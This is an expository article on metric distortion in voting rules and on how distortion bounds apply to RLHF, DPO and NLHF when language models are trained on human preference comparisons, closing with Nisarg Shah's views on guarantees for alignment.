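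The proof compares two quantities at each distance t from the best alternative:

- r is the share of voters who rank some alternative above another that is more than t closer to the best one.
- L is the chance that the lottery picks an alternative farther than t from the best one and that a random voter ranks it below everything within t.

Charikar and colleagues had shown that if L is at most γr at every t, in the worst kind of metric space, then the distortion is at most 1 + 2γ. For a maximal lottery, L is at most r and never above 1/2. For the veto lottery, L is at most r², since vetoes concentrate on distant alternatives when most voters broadly agree about which ones are distant. Either bound alone gives only γ = 1, and so a distortion of at most 3. But the average of the two bounds is at most 3r/4, which lowers the distortion bound to 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 5/2. Ye also proved that changing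 the proportions of the mixture, or weighting the stages of the veto process differently, can't improve on 5/2.

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) went further with stable lotteries, using a form that draws k alternatives independently from one lottery. The lottery is chosen so that a random voter prefers any given challenger to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). When k = 1, this is a maximal lottery. Shah picks k at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10, and requires a single lottery to meet the condition on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the proofs with substantial guidance from Shah, who verified them. Shah also proved that no probabilities for k, fixed in advance, can bring the distortion of this kind of rule below 2.136.

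In September 2026, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* proved an upper bound of 2.1248 by generalizing the stability condition again. The best possible distortion therefore lies between 2.1126 and 2.1248. No rule in the new family can achieve distortion below 2.1232, so closing the gap will take either a different kind of rule or a better lower bound.

The last few hundredths of distortion matter little for running an election, where using a lottery at all is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, address two worries about lotteries. They show that even an unlucky draw from a maximal lottery picks an alternative whose total distance from the voters is less than 8.124 times the minimum. They also show that a rule can achieve distortion below 3 by publishing a list of fixed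 maximum length and drawing from it uniformly. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026) shows that such lists can bring distortion as close to 5/2 as desired. Frank and Lederer, in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that rules designed for low metric distortion have little else to recommend them. This applies less to maximal lotteries, which date from the 1960s and are also used in some methods for training AI systems.

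### When costs are not distances

The constant 3 depends on costs obeying the triangle inequality. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, point out that costs can violate it even in the standard examples. A resident may prefer a more distant library because it is on the way to work, and a voter may follow friends or parents instead of comparing positions on issues. Costs may also rise faster than distance. If they grow with its square, the tied election has costs of 62.5 and 12.5, and the ratio rises to 5.

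The smaller loss also depends on ballots ranking alternatives exactly by distance. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) studies noisy rankings, where voters are only more likely to place nearer alternatives higher, and finds that Plurality Veto's distortion grows with the number of alternatives under such rankings.

A rule with a good metric guarantee can do terribly under unit-sum utilities. In an example adapted from Gkatzelis and colleagues, 300 voters rank x, y, z and c. One bloc of 99 ranks x first and y last, another ranks y first and z last, and a third ranks z first and x last. All three blocs rank c second. The other three voters rank c first, and each ranks a different one of x, y and z last. So x, y and z each have 99 first places and 100 last places. Each runs out of points before all the voters who rank it last have vetoed, and Plurality Veto elects c.

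If the three blocs care only about their favourites and c's three supporters are indifferent, c has a welfare of 0.75 and x has 99.75, which is 133 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of voters, whereas plurality's never exceeds m², which is 16 here. Now suppose that every voter stands at their favourite and all four alternatives are a distance of 1 apart. The voters' total distance is 297 from c and 201 from x, a ratio of only about 1.5. Part of the improvement in the metric model therefore comes from measuring distance instead of welfare. Almost nobody gets what they want if c wins, so c's welfare is a tiny fraction of x's. But a large majority of voters don't get their favourite whichever alternative wins, so the total distances are much closer.

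Someone choosing a rule may not know which model fits, but Gkatzelis and colleagues offer a deterministic rule with a guarantee in both. Their rule, Pruned Plurality Veto, removes every alternative with fewer than εn/((6 + ε)m) first places and runs Plurality Veto on the rest. Every survivor has enough first places for plurality's welfare argument to work. Pruning does little harm in the metric model because most voters' favourites survive, and some survivor's total distance to the voters is always at most 3 + ε/3 times the minimum. Plurality Veto then picks a survivor whose total distance is at most 3 times that of the best survivor, so the bound for the whole rule is 9 + ε. With ε = 1, the rule would remove c from the election above, since c has 3 first places and the threshold is about 10.7.

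Truncated Harmonic, a randomized rule, starts from the Plurality Veto winner and picks a random voter. It usually elects that winner, but it gives each alternative the voter ranks above the winner a small probability, inversely proportional to its rank. The original harmonic rule has unbounded metric distortion because it can elect any alternative, even one that every voter ranks last and that could be arbitrarily far away.

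| Rule | Metric distortion | Growth of unit-sum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | m² |
| Copeland | 5 | unbounded |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least n/m |
| Pruned Plurality Veto | at most 9 + ε | m²/ε |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n | m√m |
| Stable lottery rule for unit-sum utilities | unbounded | √m |
| Truncated Harmonic | at most 3 + ε | √m log m / ε |

The deterministic compromise has a weak unit-sum guarantee in small elections. With ε = 1, Pruned Plurality Veto guarantees a metric distortion of 10 and a unit-sum distortion of 7m², or 112 with four alternatives. Some loss is unavoidable. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule with a metric distortion of exactly 3 must have a unit-sum distortion of order m²√m or worse. It is not known whether a rule can keep the m² growth with a metric distortion below 9.

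Both compromises also need full rankings. If voters list only their top t alternatives, the best deterministic metric distortion is of order m/t, but any deterministic rule with bounded unit-sum distortion has metric distortion of order m − t + 1. With 100 alternatives and ballots that list ten, m/t is 10 and m − t + 1 is 91.

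## What does distortion imply for training AI on human comparisons?

A developer who trains a language model on human feedback also has to combine many people's preferences without knowing how strong they are. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, whose scores for responses predict these choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. In voting terms, the annotators are the voters and the possible responses are the alternatives.

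*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that when annotators rank several responses, developers often split the rankings into pairs. A ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons. Once everyone's comparisons are pooled, they show only what share of people prefer each response to each other one. Those shares are enough to run Borda, Copeland's rule or a maximal lottery, but not the stable lottery rule, which depends on how many voters prefer a response to every member of a committee.

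### One reward for people who disagree

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers a to b depends on the difference between their utilities:

P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The temperature parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Suppose a is worth 1 to someone and b is worth 0. This person picks b 12% of the time at β = 2, but only about once in 22,000 comparisons at β = 10.

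The reward model applies the same formula to the whole population, as if all the choices came from one person, with a reward r in place of βu. To see what happens when people disagree, suppose that the developer knows the exact share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair, and can give each response any reward. The best fit is the set of rewards that makes the observed choices most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives a condition for every response y:

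average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

Here z is a random draw from the responses that annotators compare. The left side is the win rate that the rewards predict for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate, which is proportional to its Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. The condition goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

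A real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the model computes them all from shared parameters in order to handle new responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a theorem by Luise Ge and others showing that, when rewards are a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can violate even unanimity. It can rank b above a when every annotator prefers a, because ranking that pair correctly would worsen the fit to other comparisons. Many developers also replace each pair's preference shares with a majority verdict before fitting, which produces Copeland's ordering instead of Borda's.

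### How noise reveals intensity

Suppose 60% of users value response a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 40% value a at 0 and b at 1. The average utility is 0.12 for a and 0.40 for b. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, a would win 60% of comparisons.

At β = 10, the first group picks a 88% of the time and the second group almost never does, so a wins about 53% of comparisons. RLHF then rewards a more than b, and a model that always answers with a achieves less than a third of the highest possible average utility. At β = 2, the first group picks a only 60% of the time, while the second picks b 88% of the time, so a wins only 41% of comparisons and b gets the higher reward. The response with the higher reward changes at a β of about 8.

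Exact rankings give a weak preference the same weight as a strong one. Noise helps because people with weak preferences make more mistakes, which partly cancel their votes. When β is small, σ is close to a straight line over the whole range of utility differences, so each person's influence is nearly proportional to how much they care.

However, this only works if annotators make fewer errors when they care more. Those who are tired or misread a response may choose wrongly just as often when they care a lot. And even with Bradley-Terry noise, comparisons don't determine welfare. At β = 10, a would also win 53% of comparisons if every user valued it at 0.0114 more than b, and then a would be the better response. If each user answers only once, we can't tell these two populations apart, however many users we ask.

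Asking each user the same question twice could distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. If the noise in the two answers is independent, 87% of the users who pick b in the divided population will pick it again, compared with 47% in the uniform one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences in some structured models.

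### How much welfare RLHF can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, defined distortion for alignment methods and proved bounds on it. In their model, users drawn at random from a population each compare random pairs of responses, and the number of users grows without limit. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 but need not add up to 1. Distortion is the highest ratio, across all populations, of the best possible average utility to the trained model's average utility.

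If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This distortion is about 1.3 at β = 2 and 5 at β = 10. It doesn't depend on the number of responses, m, whereas with exact rankings and unit-sum utilities even the best lottery has a distortion of order √m. A bound that grows with m would be useless for a language model, which can produce an enormous number of responses.

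Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. It looks for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses, that no other policy beats in users' comparisons. For a single prompt with no further constraints, that policy is a maximal lottery. Developers approximate it by training a model against its own earlier or current versions.

The proof relies on one inequality. Let u be a user's utility for NLHF's response and v their utility for the response with the highest average utility. The chance that the user prefers NLHF's response, minus the chance that they prefer the other, is at most

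(β/2)u − cv, where c = (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β))

This difference in chances rises most steeply, with slope β/2, when the two utilities are equal, so it is at most (β/2)(u − v) when u is larger. When v is larger, it is at most c(u − v), because the curve flattens as the gap widens and the size of the difference reaches c at a gap of 1. Since c is never more than β/2, both bounds are at most (β/2)u − cv. No response beats a maximal lottery, so the difference averaged over users is at least zero, and β/2 times NLHF's average utility is therefore at least c times the best average utility. The distortion is then at most β/(2c), which matches the lower bound above.

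RLHF is worse in this model, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound for RLHF of order β², far above the lower bound. In February 2026, Alipour and Goyal reduced the upper bound to exactly twice NLHF's bound. At β = 10, RLHF therefore achieves at least a tenth of the best average utility, and NLHF at least a fifth.

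Adding a third response that nobody wants can make RLHF and NLHF disagree. Suppose every user values response a at 0.2 and response c at 0, while 45% of users value response b at 1 and the rest value it at 0. At β = 10, b wins 51.5% of its comparisons with a and 72.5% with c, so NLHF always picks b. But a wins 88% of its comparisons with c. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a's overall win rate is 68% and b's is 62%, so RLHF gives a the higher reward, even though a's average utility is 0.2 and b's is 0.45.

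NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can do worse in particular cases. For example, 60% of users might value a, b and c at 0.5, 0.3 and 0, while the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0. At β = 10, RLHF favours b, which has an average utility of 0.58. NLHF picks a, which has an average utility of 0.30, because a narrowly beats b in pairwise comparisons.

RLHF's dependence on c is a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. In the first of these two examples, adding near-copies of c would increase a's lead over b even though nobody's preferences had changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Gölz and colleagues note that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have the same weakness as RLHF, since they also fit a single Bradley-Terry model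 to the votes of users who want different things.

### Staying near the reference model

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from a reference model, typically the model before RLHF. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Gölz and colleagues fix a limit and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. NLHF's distortion is still at most about β/2. RLHF's can grow exponentially with β, and if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, it has no bound that depends only on β.

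Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of responses that annotators compare and the reference model's own distribution, and is not inherent to RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In a representative case, distortion grows like βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, it is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

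The example with the worthless response gives some intuition for this. RLHF ranks a above b only because annotators often see c. If the reference model never produces c, comparing only that model's responses leaves a and b, and b gets the higher reward.

The two papers are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues allow any source of comparisons and the reply shows how much a good source helps. The practical lesson for developers who use RLHF is to collect comparisons of the reference model's responses and to be wary of reusing comparisons of another model's responses. In theory, NLHF doesn't need this precaution.

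### Noise changes which voting rules look good

Alipour and Goyal study noisy rankings as well as pairwise comparisons. In their model, a voter fills in a ranking from the top, picking each alternative from those remaining with probability proportional to e^(βu), so comparisons between any two alternatives follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table compares their results for very large electorates with the earlier results for exact rankings and unit-sum utilities.

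| Rule | Distortion with exact rankings | Distortion with noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | at least about half of e^β or of m, whichever is smaller |
| Borda | unbounded | about β |
| Copeland | unbounded | about β |
| Plurality Veto | at least n/m | at least (β ln m)/6 |
| Random dictatorship | order m√m | order m |

Plurality is the best deterministic rule for exact rankings, up to a constant, but among the worst for noisy ones. With many alternatives, a noisy first choice contains little information. Suppose a voter values one of 1,000 alternatives at 1 and the rest at 0. At β = 5, they rank it first only 13% of the time, although they place it above any particular rival more than 99% of the time. Borda and Copeland use all of those pairwise results. Their bounds are equal, which suggests that reducing comparisons to majority verdicts does little harm in the worst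 case.

As β grows, voters' rankings match their true preferences more closely, and the distortion of Borda and Copeland grows without limit. So whether Borda or plurality is safer depends on how noisy people's choices are and whether the noise reflects how much they care.

### Using features and groups

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) keep exact rankings but assume more about utilities. They describe each response by d non-negative features that add up to 1, and each voter by d weights that also add up to 1. A voter's utility for a response is the sum of the response's features, each multiplied by the voter's weight for it. The best distortion a lottery can achieve is then of order √d, however many responses there are. They achieve it by adapting the stable lottery rule that Shah helped develop for unit-sum utilities.

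Their deterministic rule is simpler. It picks the response that scores highest on each of the d features, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. If the responses are varied enough to represent every voter's weights as a mixture, the finalist for that feature scores at least 1/d on it, so the voter values that finalist at 1/d² or more. With at most d finalists, the winner gets at least n/d of the n votes. Its welfare is therefore at least n/d³, and the distortion is at most d³.

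Adding a copy of a response doesn't weaken these guarantees. But language models often represent text with thousands of features. With d = 4,096, √d is 64, so the guarantee is weak unless a few features can capture what people care about.

A developer can also avoid some of the loss by giving different users different responses. In the 60/40 example, the best single response has an average utility of 0.40, but giving each group its favourite raises the average to 0.52. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method for groups that the developer specifies in advance and that may overlap. It needs only one comparison per user and, with enough users, achieves NLHF's optimal bound for every group simultaneously. If nearly all the members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on drift from the reference model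 allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than under NLHF.

The bounds for RLHF and NLHF are theorems about a single prompt and a model that can learn any distribution over responses. The work on features and groups also includes experiments, but none involved fine-tuning a language model. Ge and colleagues ran voting rules on data from recommendation systems and opinion surveys. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion of the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. They also ran an exploratory test on six answers to one question, using ratings generated by a language model.

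### Shah's own position

Kumar Kshitij Patel interviewed Shah at the IJCAI conference in August 2024 (Patel 2025, *Interview with Nisarg Shah*). Shah described turning from fairness to the broader problem of value alignment, where the value could be fairness, safety or something else. Shah thinks good average performance is enough for a task like translation, but fairness and safety call for provable guarantees.

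A member of Shah's group was exploring the use of sortition, selecting a panel by lottery, to choose annotators whose norms and values provably represent the population. Shah told Patel that this would not be enough, because the trained model needs guarantees too. He thought reinforcement learning might not have enough structure to provide them, and said it "remains to be seen" whether fairness guarantees on the input can carry over to the output.

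Sortition does not by itself remove distortion. A representative panel protects against annotators who differ from the model's users, but Gölz and colleagues already assume that annotators are drawn at random from the population. In the 60/40 example at β = 10, a perfectly representative panel would still favour a.

The theorem on NLHF partly answers Shah's question about training, since its welfare guarantee still holds when the model must stay near a reference model. But the theorem assumes a perfectly flexible model and doesn't cover prompts that annotators never saw. Linear reward models can violate unanimity, which shows how a guarantee can fail when those idealized conditions don't hold.

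The theorems on distortion in RLHF, DPO and NLHF are all by researchers other than Shah. Shah has shown an interest in the subject. Shah's curriculum vitae lists talks called "Social Choice for AI Alignment" (June 2024) and "Can LLMs Make Fair Decisions?" (March 2025), and Shah moderated the University of Toronto seminar *Who decides what AI values*, where Kate Larson spoke about aligning models with diverse values. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites "Fairness perceptions of large language models", a paper by Benjamin Cookson, Soroush Ebadian and Shah whose title suggests it is about fairness rather than distortion. Shah's August 2026 paper on distortion is about metric voting.
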